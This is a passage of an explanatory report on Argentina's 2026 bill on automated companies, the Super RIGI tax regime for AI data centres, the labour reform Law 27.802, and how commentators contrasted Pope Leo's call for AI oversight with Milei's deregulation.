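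The bill's rules against money laundering are stricter than its reputation suggests. A DAO must identify all members before they can acquire a share and keep each share linked to its holder's identity. If it changes its software to remove these checks, it dissolves automatically once it registers the change. A DAO that has to report to the financial intelligence unit must make one of its human representatives the compliance officer. The bill also bans owners from hiding behind someone else's name, and makes both them and their front men liable without limit. Enforcement will be difficult when the real owner lives abroad and controls the company through several other companies, as it already is for companies of every kind.

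Article 14 probably adds little to the reasons employers already have to replace people with software, because it gives no financial reward for having no staff. The objection about jobs is still understandable, since an automated company by definition needs no employees.

### The bill in the Senate

According to Senado de la Nación's *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*, Sturzenegger defended the bill in June with Paula Taddei, an official from the president's legal secretariat, and Alejandro Ramírez, who heads the companies registry in Buenos Aires. The committee planned to continue a week later, but the debate stalled until August. Ybarra wrote at the time that it resumed despite criticism of several of the minister's other projects.

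Specialists disagreed about the bill at a hearing on 19 August, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026). Bullrich answered the critics there with her promise that each automated company would have a responsible person. She wanted to make sure that responsibility was not lost and that there was no "disaster" behind some of these companies.

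iProfesional called the change radical. Compared with the text of May, it looks smaller. Bullrich said that the administration should include at least one legal person with sufficient ability to control automated systems, and Article 88 already required a human or legal person. The new elements would be the test of ability and, presumably, an end to the argument that an SAS could do without administrators altogether.

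The change may also do little for the victims of an accident. In the cold store example, Valeria could appoint a second company as administrator, also with $10,000. If that company was at fault, the exporters could recover $20,000 instead of $10,000, but would still be $980,000 short unless a court also held one of the people behind it liable. Requiring the responsible person to have insurance or substantial assets would help the exporters far more than requiring technical ability.

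A bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, goes further on this point. *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* also provides for automated companies, DAOs and registration within 24 hours, but it requires every company to have an identifiable human who is responsible for it and lives in Argentina. Local residence matters because a judgment against an administrator in a distant country can take years to enforce. The requirement might deter some of the foreign founders Milei wants to attract, although they could hire a local administrator.

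In August the governing bloc did not expect a vote on the bill before the second week of September, and the bill had apparently still not come to a vote by early December 2026. Infobae's *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II, el Senado aprobó* (2026) lists electoral changes, controls on online betting and a register of parents who owe child support among the results of a long Senate session in late November, but not the company reform.

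Congress's ordinary session ended on 30 November. Unless Milei extends it or puts the bill on the agenda of an extraordinary session, senators will have to wait until March to consider it. The lower house would then have to approve the bill, and the law would take effect 180 days after publication. Even if both chambers passed it before the end of December, nobody could found an automated company under it before the middle of 2027.

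### The Pope's objection and the bill

Leo's objection of 30 October applies to Milei's June description of the bill, but not directly to the bill itself, because the bill grants AI systems no legal personality.

His worry that the people responsible may disappear from view still matters for automated companies. Article 88 sets no limit on how many companies one person may administer, so a retired accountant could lend her name to 300 automated ones for a monthly fee. On paper, each would have a human administrator with a name and an address. But if an agent wrongly cut off a customer's service, she could not explain the decision and might not know that the company had made it.

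Article 102 obliges her to supervise all 300 agents, and a court could easily find that she had not. The victims could then claim her savings and her flat, which might cover one small accident. They could hold her responsible, as Leo asks, but nobody could give them the explanation he also asks for. Senators could come closer to meeting his demands by limiting the number of automated companies that one person may administer, requiring administrators to keep records of what the agents decide, and making the companies buy insurance. These are all *ex ante* rules, but they would apply to the company and its administrator, not to the AI model.

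## Whether the absence of AI rules attracts investment

Milei's government expects its refusal to regulate AI in advance to attract foreign companies. Demian Reidel, then the head of Milei's council of economic advisers, told the Financial Times in mid-2024 that investing in Argentina would give technology companies a hedge against growing regulatory risks in the United States and Europe. He said in the interview, which El Cronista published in Spanish, that "extremely restrictive" rules had finished off AI in Europe and that the same might happen in California. He expected companies to start moving staff out of Europe and promised to welcome them.

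The absence of AI rules will attract investment to Argentina only if foreign rules cost companies a lot, moving to Argentina frees them from those costs, and Argentina is a better destination than other countries with few AI rules.

### What a company could move

AI rules usually depend on where the customer is. The European Union's AI Act covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output. For example, a Buenos Aires company that sells software for ranking job applicants to a bank in Madrid has to meet the same European requirements as a Spanish company, but it doesn't if it sells the software to a bank in Rosario. Moving to Argentina therefore frees a company from European rules only for sales outside Europe, and it could have made those sales without moving.

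| Activity | How easily it moves | What the company would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a company | Within days | Foreign company law, but not foreign rules on its products |
| Developing AI | Within months, if staff agree to move | Little in the EU, where the AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market |
| Running a data centre | Over years, at great expense | Local planning limits, power shortages and opposition from neighbors |

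Most of the AI investment announced in Argentina is for data centres, which AI laws affect least. These laws mainly regulate models and their uses, while data centre owners deal mostly with electricity, water, land and taxes. Argentina could probably adopt a fairly strict law on software used in hiring without losing any data centres.

Reidel's hedge makes more sense if it includes these local obstacles. Leila Miller, who surveyed the Argentine projects for Reuters in September 2026, writes that the largest technology companies face campaigns against data centres. In the United States, critics blame the centres for higher utility bills, strained power grids and environmental damage. Argentina has had no such backlash yet, but it also has no large data centres.

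Some regulation also helps Argentina sell services abroad. The EU lets companies send personal data to Argentina without extra safeguards because it considers Argentine data protection adequate. If Milei repealed Argentina's data protection law to please AI companies, software exporters with European clients could lose this advantage.

### RIGI and the Super RIGI

The government also offers large tax benefits through RIGI, its existing regime for large investments, which is open to technology projects. In May 2026 it proposed the Super RIGI, a more generous version for new industries, in *Mensaje N° 181/2026* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026). The RIGI tax rate and stability terms below come from The Next Web's *Tech companies are scouting Argentine Patagonia for AI data centres, Reuters reports*.

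| | RIGI | Super RIGI (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum investment | Generally $200 million | $1 billion, a fifth of it within two years |
| Who qualifies | Energy, mining, technology, tourism and some other sectors | Activities that are new to Argentina or still experimental there |
| Corporate income tax | 25 percent | 15 percent |
| Guaranteed stability | 30 years for tax, customs and currency rules | The same, plus social security rules |

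Large companies ordinarily pay income tax at 35 percent, so a data centre with a taxable profit of $100 million a year would pay $35 million under the ordinary rules, $25 million under RIGI and $15 million under the Super RIGI. Under the Super RIGI, it could also deduct 60 percent of its investment in the first year and 20 percent in each of the next two, according to El Litoral's *El Senado busca el dictamen del super-Rigi* (2026). Fast deductions are valuable to data centres because AI chips go out of date quickly. Employers would pay a single 10 percent social security contribution for new staff, and companies could take disputes with the state to international arbitration.

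The $1 billion threshold excludes nearly all the automated companies that Sturzenegger hopes for. Article 7 also limits the legal forms a project may take and leaves out the simplified company (SAS).

The definition of a new activity in Article 4 does not name data centres, although The Next Web reports that the bill does. They are absent from the definition in both the government's text and the version from the lower house's committees, Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Orden del Día Nº 149* (2026). The definition covers services linked to "strategic" technological and digital infrastructure. Argentina already has 42 data centres, according to Global Voices' *The human cost of the data center push in Latin America* (2026), so for a huge AI site to qualify, officials would have to decide that it is a different activity from a small server hall in Buenos Aires. They probably would, because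 the government expected the first investments under the bill to be in data centres, according to an El Cronista report from before the bill went to Congress.

AADEAA's *Súper RIGI* (2026), a civil-society position paper, calls the bill a blank cheque for big technology companies, with 30 years of guarantees and no verifiable obligations in return. This is somewhat overstated, because companies must meet an investment minimum and deadlines to qualify. The criticism is fairer about jobs, since applicants must estimate how many people they will employ, but the committees' text sets no minimum. Companies must also spend a fifth of their supplier budget on local suppliers, but only if those suppliers match the market on price and quality.

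The committees' text also requires applicants to show, before approval, that a project will not endanger natural resources or the local supply of water and power. During the Senate negotiations, provincial governors wanted data centres to generate their own electricity, M24Digital's *Súper RIGI* (2026) reports. The government agreed to require large ones to have their own electrical substations, according to M24Digital's *Super-RIGI* (2026). These are *ex ante* rules, although they bind only companies that want the tax benefits. The government therefore accepts advance conditions on data centres but not on the AI models they run.

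The lower house has approved the bill, Bertolotti reports in *Diputados aprobó el Súper RIGI*. *El Senado avanza con el Súper RIGI* (Premici, 2026) reports that Senate committees signed their report, with changes to the bill, on 20 November. The bill is on the agenda for the extraordinary sessions of 1 to 31 December, according to Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más*. If the Senate passes the changed text, the lower house will have to vote again.

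The existing RIGI gives some idea of how much investment Argentina can attract with tax and stability terms, without any promise about AI. bne IntelliNews' *Argentina unveils 'Super RIGI' bill to attract billion-dollar technology investments* reported that the existing regime had drawn 36 proposals worth $85 billion, mostly in mining and energy, and that the government had approved 12 of them, worth $17.2 billion. A lithium mine gains nothing from the absence of AI rules. AI companies could use the same regime and also had Milei's promise not to regulate them, but they have been slower to commit. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies can build data centres in other countries, such as Chile, while mining companies have to go where the lithium is.

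### Announced projects and actual construction

The largest project is Stargate Argentina, which the government announced on 10 October 2025. OpenAI had signed only a letter of intent with Sur Energy, a local company, according to The Real Deal's *OpenAI, Argentina partner on massive $25B Patagonia data center* (2025).

| Project | Announced or reported | Sum | Commitment | Construction by September 2026 |
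|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Sur Energy, Patagonia | October 2025 | Up to $25 billion | Letter of intent | None; no site chosen as of August |
| Salesforce, AI capacity | By July 2026 | $500 million over five years | Company plan | Unclear |
| Green Capital, Chubut | July 2026 | $3 billion for the first stage | Land lease under way; needs investors | None reported |
| Pampa Energía, Neuquén | September 2026 | Almost $900 million, for electrical infrastructure only | Quoting energy prices to interested companies | None reported |
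| FlexDomes, Neuquén | September 2026 | $1.4 billion for the first stage | Looking for investors | None reported |
| Free trade zone, Bahía Blanca | September 2026 | Not given | Pampa has agreed to supply 30 megawatts; investment agreements pending | Work begun on an IT park |

The OpenAI project accounts for about four-fifths of the money in the table. According to the Foreign Ministry study *Argentina como hub de inteligencia artificial*, a joint venture between Sur Energy and a cloud infrastructure developer would build the data centre, and OpenAI would buy its computing power. The data centre would reach 500 megawatts, with the first 100 running by the end of 2027. In August 2026 Sur Energy's co-founder, Emiliano Kargieman, said he was still working with the province of Neuquén to find a site and that OpenAI had not yet signed the final contract. The 2027 date now looks very hard to meet.

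The other sums are also far from certain. Green Capital, a Polish company, talks of eventually reaching 3,000 megawatts but plans to apply for an investment regime only in 2027. Pampa's potential customers want to start with a pilot of 20 to 40 megawatts. The Next Web wrote in September that almost none of the projects had started construction and that none of the announced capacity was running.

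The same article lists Amazon and Alphabet among the companies looking at Patagonia, apparently a misreading of the Reuters report it summarizes. According to Miller, Amazon is going ahead with a very large data centre in Chile, and Alphabet's Google is building one in Uruguay. Both countries have national AI strategies, which evidently did not deter either company. But a strategy is much less restrictive than a law, so this does not show how the companies would respond to strict rules.

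### Peter Thiel's visit

Peter Thiel, the American investor who co-founded the data analytics company Palantir and opposes AI regulation, met Milei at the presidential palace on 23 April 2026. Richard Sanders, a former US diplomat, describes the visit in Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams* (2026). Milei called Thiel a fellow anarcho-capitalist. Thiel reportedly bought a house for $12 million but did not appear to have sought residency.

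The visit has had few documented results. Miller reports that a regulatory filing in August showed Thiel had bought 1 percent of Vista Energy, an oil producer in the Vaca Muerta shale formation. Neither she nor Sanders mentions Thiel investing in an Argentine AI company or data centre.

Many Argentines saw Milei's Financial Times article, which appeared six weeks later, as a political result of Thiel's visit. Elisa Carrió, who leads the opposition party Civic Coalition, warned in an open letter of a "private totalitarianism" of one corporation, Thiel's. The timing suggests a possible link, and Milei and Thiel may well have discussed AI. But Reidel had promised light regulation in 2024 and Sturzenegger had argued against AI laws since early 2025, so the policy did not begin with the visit.

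### The official case for Argentina

The Foreign Ministry's study, which makes the official case for investment in detail, does not list the absence of AI rules among Argentina's advantages. It counts the country's evolving legal and institutional framework as an asset, on the grounds that investors need predictability. It also cites a 2019 national AI plan whose aims included developing regulation.

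The ministry's case for investment relies mainly on energy, climate and people. Patagonia has strong winds, and Vaca Muerta has gas. The cold air lowers the cost of cooling servers. Argentina has 142 universities and university institutes and more than 348,000 employees in knowledge-based companies, and its working day overlaps with those of the United States and Europe. Exports of knowledge-based services reached $8.9 billion in 2024, about 9 percent of the country's total exports.

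These are real strengths, but the study was written to promote the country. It lists Patagonia's proximity to high-voltage lines and fibre-optic cables as an advantage, whereas Miller's sources name infrastructure and connectivity as the main obstacles. In July the communications agency announced plans for a second landing station for undersea cables. Sanders adds that the national grid barely meets existing demand and that water could be scarce in the dry south. Skilled workers are a better reason to invest in software development than in data centres, which need relatively few people once running.

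Other officials also say little about AI rules when they explain what investors need. At a business conference, Sturzenegger named property rights, financing, infrastructure and openness as the priorities for growth, according to AS/COA's *Buenos Aires 2026* (2026). In its message on the Super RIGI, the government blames Argentina's absence from the AI industry on decades of unstable rules, high taxes, currency restrictions and regulation that discouraged large investments. Argentina had no AI law in those decades, so the lack of one was not enough to attract the industry.

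### Money and elections

In the 2024 article about Reidel, the political risk analyst Ignacio Labaqui said that technology companies would want Argentina to remove its capital controls before they invested. Milei has since lifted many of them. El Destape's *Milei envió dos nuevos proyectos a extraordinarias con bajas impositivas* (2026) lists the official dollar at 1,640 pesos on 3 December 2026 and the dollar that companies obtain by trading securities at about 1,751. The gap of almost 7 percent suggests that companies still cannot move money out entirely freely. The Super RIGI would let exporters keep control of 20 percent of their foreign earnings at first and all of them within three years.

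Borrowing costs are a bigger problem. Argentina's country risk, the extra interest the state pays on its dollar bonds compared with the United States, was 996 basis points that day, or almost 10 percentage points. A project that paid the same premium on $1 billion of debt would owe about $100 million a year in extra interest, five times what the Super RIGI would save the data centre in the earlier example compared with ordinary taxes. A company with a rich parent or reliable customers abroad could borrow more cheaply than the state, but few AI rules would cost a data centre anything close to $100 million a year.

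Investors also worry about who will win the 2027 presidential election. Luis Schilling of iMasons, a US association of data centre professionals, has three times postponed a tour of Patagonian sites for companies, now planned for February. He told Miller the companies would feel more comfortable if Milei were re-elected. Hadassa Lutz, who advises data centre developers, said they would take the risk once the uncertainty over the election and the Super RIGI was resolved.

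Milei's promise may still have helped attract investment. "Two years ago, nobody would talk about Argentina," a market analyst told Miller, and a president who courts Silicon Valley in person gets more attention than tax rates alone. But inflation fell, RIGI came into force and ties with Washington grew closer in the same period, so the effect of the promise is hard to separate from the effects of these other changes.

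The promise of no AI rules is also the least secure part of the offer. The Super RIGI message guarantees stable tax, customs, social security and currency rules for 30 years but does not mention AI rules. A future Congress could pass Brügge's or Pagano's bill without changing those guarantees. An investor might argue in arbitration that the new duties violated its right to continued operation, which the Super RIGI bill also protects, but the possibility of such a claim would be a weak reason to choose Argentina over Chile.

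## Labour law and employment under Milei

Labour law largely determines how fast an employer can replace a clerk with an AI agent that can do the job, and how much it costs. Milei's government loosened that law in early 2026, a few months before it sent Congress the bill on automated companies.

Congreso de la Nación's *Ley de Modernización Laboral* (2026), or Law 27.802, has 218 articles and rewrites much of the Labor Contract Law of 1974. The lower house passed it by 135 votes to 115, and the Senate gave final approval on 27 February, according to El Destape's *Las últimas noticias de la reforma laboral de Milei hoy*. The government enacted it on 6 March, according to DLA Piper's *Argentina's Labor Modernization Bill 27.802* (2026), and most of it took effect immediately.

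Milei had already changed some of the rules in 2024 with the *Ley Bases*, a broad package of economic reforms that lengthened the trial period for new employees. In *Ley de Modernización Laboral. Un análisis pormenorizado de sus componentes principales*, Beccaria and Maurizio (2026) see the new law as a continuation of earlier measures in both its aims and components.

| Subject | Before | Under Law 27.802 |
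|---|---|---|
| Severance | One month's pay per year of service | The same, with a narrower definition of pay and a fund to help employers cover it |
| Working hours | Eight a day or 48 a week, which only collective agreements could average out | Employer and employee may agree on an hours bank in writing |
| Collective agreements | A later agreement of different scope prevailed if it was better for workers | The agreement with the narrower scope prevails |
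| Strikes | Minimum service in a short list of sectors, at a level to be negotiated | At least 75 percent of normal service in essential sectors and 50 percent in many others |
| Delivery and ride apps | No special law, so judges decided who was an employee | Couriers and drivers are independent, with some rights against the app |
| Remote work | A special law of 2020 | Repeal of that law from 1 January 2027 |

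### Dismissal and severance

An employer who dismisses someone without cause must still pay a month's salary for every year of service, but the law now excludes the annual bonus, holiday pay and other irregular bonuses from the calculation. It also keeps a cap of three times the average wage in the relevant collective agreement, although the cap cannot reduce the salary used in the calculation to less than 67 percent of the worker's actual salary. The Supreme Court imposed that floor in 2004, so Congress mostly wrote existing case law into the statute here.

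For example, if a programmer earns 6 million pesos a month and the cap is 3 million, the calculation uses 67 percent of her salary, or 4.02 million. After ten years she would receive 40.2 million pesos.

Article 51 also makes severance the only compensation for an unjustified dismissal. A worker who accepts it cannot bring any other claim connected with the dismissal, unless the employer committed a crime. Suppose a company uses software to choose whom to dismiss, and most of the people chosen are over 50. Argentina's anti-discrimination law offers them compensation, but Article 51 seems to prevent anyone who accepts severance from claiming it. Judges will probably have to decide which law prevails.

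The law creates labor assistance funds to help employers pay severance. Large companies contribute 1 percent of payroll every month and small and medium-sized ones 2.5 percent, and in return the law lowers their social security contributions. Each employer has one account for its whole workforce and still owes whatever the account cannot cover. Severance of one month's salary per year of service equals about 8.3 percent of annual pay, so before investment returns, payments into the fund cover roughly 12 percent of the severance that staff accumulate at a large company and 30 percent at a small or medium-sized one. The account is enough to cover severance if few people leave each year, but not if there is a mass dismissal.

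Severance adds a one-off cost to automation. Suppose an insurer has 40 claims handlers with eight years of service each, and AI agents could replace them at a quarter of the cost. The insurer pays the handlers 520 monthly salaries a year, including the annual bonus, so it would save 390 a year. It would owe 320 in severance and recover that in about ten months. If its severance fund already held 100 monthly salaries, it would pay the other 220 itself and recover that in about seven months. Severance this size might delay replacing workers, but it would rarely prevent it when the software is much cheaper.

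### Hours, bargaining and strikes

Under the new rules, an employee can agree to work longer on some days and take the time off on others, without overtime pay. The employer must keep a reliable record of the hours. An employer and the union representatives in a company can also agree to average out the working day, as long as employees get 12 hours of rest between shifts and 35 hours of rest each week. An employee could then work a 48-hour week as four 12-hour days. A nurse with a long commute might prefer this schedule, but a job applicant with no other offers will find it hard to refuse.

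The law goes further for people who work in shift teams. An older statute let them exceed eight hours a day and 48 a week only if their average over at least three weeks stayed within those limits. The new text still lets them exceed the limits but drops the averaging condition.

The changes to bargaining matter more for AI, because the government will not write rules on new technology and unions are the most likely source of them. If the bank workers' union negotiated a national agreement that required retraining before automation, a single bank could now sign a company agreement without that requirement, and the company agreement would prevail. A union with members in only one company can also take over the bargaining there if it has had more dues-paying members than the national union for six months. Letting company agreements prevail could also help workers, if a profitable software firm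 agreed to better terms than its industry did.

When a collective agreement expires, its clauses on pay and individual working conditions stay in force until a new agreement replaces them. Clauses that set out obligations between the union and the employer lapse unless both want to keep them. A promise to consult the union before introducing new software would probably be one of these clauses.

The law limits strikes in far more sectors than before. Its list of essential services now includes schools, telecommunications, waste collection and commercial aviation. A second list, of sectors that must maintain half of normal service, covers banks, electronic commerce, hotels, the food industry, broadcasting and any production committed to export. Unions in these sectors must also give five days' notice. Milei had tried to impose similar minimums by decree in December 2023, but labour courts suspended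 them.

Automation weakens strikes in a way that no labor law controls. If software already handles half of a bank's customers, the bank can provide the minimum service required during a strike even if every clerk walks out, so the clerks have less bargaining power.

### Apps, surveillance and automated decisions

Law 27.802 contains some rules on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and discipline workers. They apply to people who deliver goods or carry passengers through an app. The law treats them as independent and lets them choose their hours and refuse any order. It then gives them several rights and specifies that none of these makes them employees:

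- to know the criteria by which the app groups them, as far as trade secrets allow;
- to receive an explanation if the app suspends them, speak to a human operator and reply;
- to take their data to another app in a common format;
- to have accident insurance, although the parties decide between themselves who pays for it.

In this small area, Milei's government has accepted *ex ante* regulation of automated decisions. If an app locks out a courier in Rosario after a customer complains, she can find out why and give her side. But the law does not entitle her to an independent review or to the return of her account. Because she is not an employee, she also has no claim to severance if the lockout is permanent.

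The law gives employees no similar right to an explanation, including warehouse workers whose pace is set by software. Remote workers will also lose protection when the 2020 law on remote work ends. That law bans surveillance software that violates their privacy and gives unions a part in designing monitoring systems. It stays in force until 1 January 2027, according to El Cronista's *El fin del teletrabajo* (2026), which puts the number of remote workers at almost three million. After that date, they will depend on general privacy law and their contracts.

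### What the law does about automation and retraining

The law does not regulate automation, but it repeals some older rules that did. In 1995 Congress added a chapter on vocational training to the Labor Contract Law. *La formación profesional como derecho fundamental y como política pública laboral* explains that the first of the chapter's seven articles declared training a fundamental right of all workers. The others required employers to provide training, entitled unions to information about new technology, and let a union ask for courses when a company introduced such technology. Employees could also spend some working hours each year on training of their choice, if their collective agreement provided for it.

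The reform repeals the whole chapter and restores only its first article, almost word for word. Workers keep the fundamental right but lose the provisions that specified who had to do what. Under the old chapter, a union could ask for retraining, but the employer did not have to agree. The chapter was still the closest thing in Argentine law to Leo's proposal that retraining should accompany every introduction of AI.

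Unions keep some access to information. In company-level bargaining, Article 149 requires the parties to exchange information about planned technological changes and training. A company that starts the official crisis procedure must also tell the union about new technology, retraining and possible transfers. These duties could give the insurer's claims handlers some warning, but only if their union is negotiating with the insurer or the insurer has started the crisis procedure.

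The law also creates a public training program with two parts. One teaches reading, mathematics and digital skills, mainly to people who did not finish school, and the other gives initial training for a trade with good prospects in the region. The program may help a young person looking for a first job, but it offers little to a 50-year-old accountant whose work an AI agent has taken over.

Congress also revised the definition of the employment contract. Under the 1974 text, the contract's main object was the productive and creative activity of the human being, and it involved an exchange with an economic purpose "only afterwards". The new text treats that activity as part of the exchange. Few lawsuits will depend on this change, but the 1974 order of priority was closer to Catholic social teaching.

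### The reform in the courts

The General Confederation of Labor (CGT), Argentina's main union federation, asked judges to suspend the law. By late April a labor appeals court had lifted an early injunction, and another court had ruled that the case belonged in the federal administrative courts, as the government wanted, according to Punto Biz's *El Gobierno anota un punto en la batalla judicial* (2026). The administrative courts also refused to suspend the reform. Their refusal became final in July, and the law stayed in force (Save, *Revés para la CGT*, 2026). The judges had not yet decided whether it was constitutional (Asteriscos.Tv, *La Justicia rechazó un pedido de la CGT*, 2026).

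Workers had more success against Article 55, which applies to lawsuits that were already under way. When inflation is high, the method of updating an old debt can matter more than the original sum. If a worker sued for 1 million pesos years ago, inflation plus 3 percent annual interest might bring her claim to 10 million today. Article 55 requires the judge to use a bank deposit rate instead, with a floor of 6.7 million and a ceiling of 10 million, so she could lose a third of the claim's value because the trial was slow.

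In August a chamber of the labor appeals court found that a key article of the labor reform violated the constitution on three points, while other labor judges disagreed, according to La Nación's *La Justicia declaró inconstitucional un artículo clave de la reforma laboral* (2026). Olveira (2026), in *Reforma laboral*, reported another ruling against the interest formula in October. On 5 November, iProfesional's *La Corte definió cómo se actualizarán las indemnizaciones en juicios laborales abiertos* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had then settled how judges should update awards in open lawsuits. Pokorowski (2026), in *La Corte ratificó un artículo de la reforma laboral*, writes that the Court upheld an article of the reform and limited the adjustment for inflation, but also struck down caps that reduced what workers collect.

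The reform obliges labor judges to follow Supreme Court precedents and treats an unexplained departure as misconduct. But these rulings concern money in old cases. New claims grow with inflation plus 3 percent a year, and the new rules on hours, bargaining, strikes and app-based work were in force in late 2026.

### Cheaper dismissals and new jobs

The reform's declared aims are to modernize the labor market, reduce lawsuits and promote registered employment, meaning jobs that employers declare to the state and pay social security contributions for. The reasoning is that employers should register more jobs if the costs of dismissals and lawsuits are lower and more predictable. A baker deciding whether to hire an assistant considers the wage, the cost of letting the assistant go if sales fall, and the risk that a lawsuit could ruin the bakery. If those costs are high, she may hire nobody or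 pay someone in cash.

The law also subsidises hiring directly. An employer who hires an eligible worker, such as someone without a registered job on 10 December 2025, pays 5 percent of the salary in the main social security contributions for four years, instead of the usual 18 percent or slightly more. Employers lose the benefit if they use it to replace existing staff. Those who register workers they had been paying off the books can have at least 70 percent of the unpaid contributions forgiven.

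The reform's critics say it will make working conditions worse, according to El Destape's summary of their case. The unions' position has some economic logic besides the defense of acquired rights. A baker with no customers will not hire an assistant just because dismissal is cheap, but can now dismiss a current assistant at lower cost. Severance pay discourages both hiring and firing, so economic theory does not predict whether reducing it will raise total employment. In a growing economy the extra hiring may well come first, but in a shrinking one the extra dismissals probably will.

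AI makes the government's argument harder to assess, because lower dismissal costs encourage companies both to try out new employees and to replace existing ones with software. The contribution discount partly offsets the incentive to replace workers by making them cheaper relative to software, but it ends after four years and does not apply to employees hired before the reform.

### Registered jobs since 2023

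The best official source on registered employment is SIPA, the state pension system, because employers report their staff to it every month. Argentina lost 59,035 registered private jobs between the reform and August, including 13,640 in August alone, according to SIPA data reported in *Reforma laboral* (Núñez, 2026). July's loss of 12,716 jobs was the fourteenth monthly fall in a row and the largest of the year up to that point (Greco, 2026, *Según el SIPA, el empleo formal privado cae hace 14 meses*).

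The decline does not show that the reform destroyed jobs, because it began about nine months before the law took effect, and six months is too short a time to judge a change in employers' habits. But the promised jobs had not appeared by August, and hiring, which the reform should affect first, was very weak. *Crisis del empleo registrado* (Ballatore Nisenbaum, 2026) cites a report in which the consultancy C-P found that new registered hiring was at its lowest since 2002, when Argentina was in financial collapse.

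Argentina lost 246,300 formal private jobs after November 2023, the month before Milei took office, according to a count by the economic consultancy Invecq cited in iProfesional's *El empleo privado perdió 46.000 puestos* (2026). The count appeared in September and probably ran to June. Adding the July and August losses brings the total to about 273,000, or roughly 4 percent of registered private employment.

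Milei's supporters can point out that weak formal job growth predates his government. In May 2026 the private sector had about as many formal workers as in July 2016, according to Perfil's *La "década perdida"* (2026). The old labor law was in force for most of that decade and did not produce jobs either. Supporters can also cite economic growth of more than 4 percent in 2025, though registered private employment was falling in the second half of that year. Much of the growth came from finance, farming and mining, which need few additional workers when output rises.

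Unemployment has risen less than these losses might suggest. INDEC, the national statistics institute, put it at 5.7 percent in the last quarter of 2023, 7.9 percent in early 2025 and 6.6 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Most Argentines cannot afford to stay unemployed for long. A factory worker who loses his job may start driving for an app or selling food from home, and INDEC then counts him as employed. About 43 percent of workers had informal jobs in mid-2025, and Perfil reports that surveys in 2026 found that work with fewer protections was still increasing. Under Leo's test of access to work for all, the quality of these jobs matters as much as the unemployment rate.

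### The figure of 465,811 lost jobs

The research center CEPA estimates that 465,811 registered private jobs were lost, about 70 percent more than the total from the pension records. Correo published the estimate alongside Leo's speech at UCA. The two figures may differ partly because they count different groups of workers.

An earlier CEPA report, based on data from the state regulator of work-accident insurance, found that Argentina had lost more than 341,000 registered jobs and 28,262 employers between November 2023 and April 2026, according to Primera Fuente's *En 28 meses se perdieron más de 341.000 empleos registrados* (2026). Public employees have this insurance too, so the count can include state jobs that Milei cut. If the newer figure uses the same data, "registered jobs" would be more accurate than "registered private jobs".

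The increase from 341,000 to 465,811 is also hard to explain by time alone. Argentina would have had to lose another 125,000 jobs in the few months after April, more than twice the private losses that SIPA recorded between the reform and August. CEPA may have changed its coverage or method, or the insurance data may include losses that the pension data do not. For registered private jobs, the safer figure is about 273,000, which is still a large loss. Leo's argument about unemployment does not depend on which number is right.

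### How much of this is due to AI?

AI has probably caused very little of the job loss so far. About 200,000 of the 246,300 job losses Invecq counted occurred before 2026, when AI agents were much less capable than today. Industry and commerce have led the decline, according to El Ancasti's *Desde la reforma laboral, el sector privado perdió casi 60 mil empleos*. If AI were the main cause, the largest losses should be among office clerks, customer service staff, translators and programmers.

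Three other causes fit the pattern better. Milei's government stopped most public works soon after taking office, so construction workers lost their jobs, and it cut state staff. It made imports easier and cheaper, so a textile factory in La Rioja now has to compete with Chinese clothes. Households whose wages had lost value also bought less, which hurt shops. These causes overlap. If a shop assistant loses her job because a nearby factory closed, no statistic will show whether imports or weak demand was to blame.

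The low rate of hiring is harder to interpret, because AI could well reduce hiring before it leads to layoffs. A company that starts using AI agents may dismiss nobody but not replace the people who leave, especially if severance is expensive. But hiring was just as weak in 2002, when AI was not a factor, so a general slump is enough to explain the figure. To detect an effect of AI, researchers would have to compare occupations within the same industry, for example whether banks have cut back more on hiring clerks than on hiring security guards.

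Exposure studies estimate which jobs AI could affect but do not measure job losses. Researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO) divide each occupation into tasks, score how well generative AI could perform each task, and count the people in high-scoring occupations. In 2025 they estimated that a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure and that 3.3 percent are in the most exposed group, which consists largely of clerical jobs. A 2024 study by the ILO and the World Bank found that between 26 and 38 percent of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean were exposed, but only 2 to 5 percent were at risk of full automation.

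If those regional shares held for Argentina's roughly 6.1 million registered private jobs, AI could fully automate between 122,000 and 305,000 of them. The total job loss since 2023 falls within this range, but that is a coincidence and does not show that AI caused the loss. The true range may be higher, since clerical work is more common in registered jobs than in the informal economy. The estimates also predate today's AI agents, which can take over more of a job.

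Exposure to AI also leads to job losses at different speeds. A large bank in Buenos Aires can buy the same software as a bank in New York, but the software saves it less money because Argentine wages are lower. Many small companies still keep their accounts partly on paper and would have to digitize them first. Both factors give Argentina some time to prepare, although the repeal of the old training rules leaves unions and employers to negotiate most of the preparation themselves.

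## How Argentine commentators drew the contrast and how accurate it is

Antonio L. Martínez's Perfil column went online on the evening of 12 November, the day after Leo left for Peru. Martínez has degrees in computing and data science and teaches computer architecture and programming at the Universidad del Salvador. He also works as an application security analyst for the Buenos Aires city government, a job that involves finding flaws in programs before attackers do, and as a forensic computing expert, which involves working out afterwards what a program did. He therefore has experience of control both before and after the fact, though he does not draw on it in the column.

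### Martínez's argument

Martínez calls it a paradox that an English-speaking pope with a North American education, the most "technological" in modern history, came to Buenos Aires to talk about algorithms, work and dignity rather than miracles. Martínez thinks the Pope's doctrine on AI makes Silicon Valley and the Argentine government equally uncomfortable. After discussing the UCA speech, the stories of Babel and Nehemiah, and the October address, he turns to Argentina, where he finds the contrast "inevitable".

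He contrasts the Pope's call for legal frameworks, independent oversight and distribution of technological power with a government that bets on total deregulation as a competitive advantage, offering limited liability for companies, tax benefits for anyone who operates with AI agents in the country, and no prior controls. He describes these as two philosophies, one holding that regulation gives progress a direction without holding it back, and the other that any regulation is an obstacle. He ends with a question he takes from Nehemiah about what we are building and for whom.

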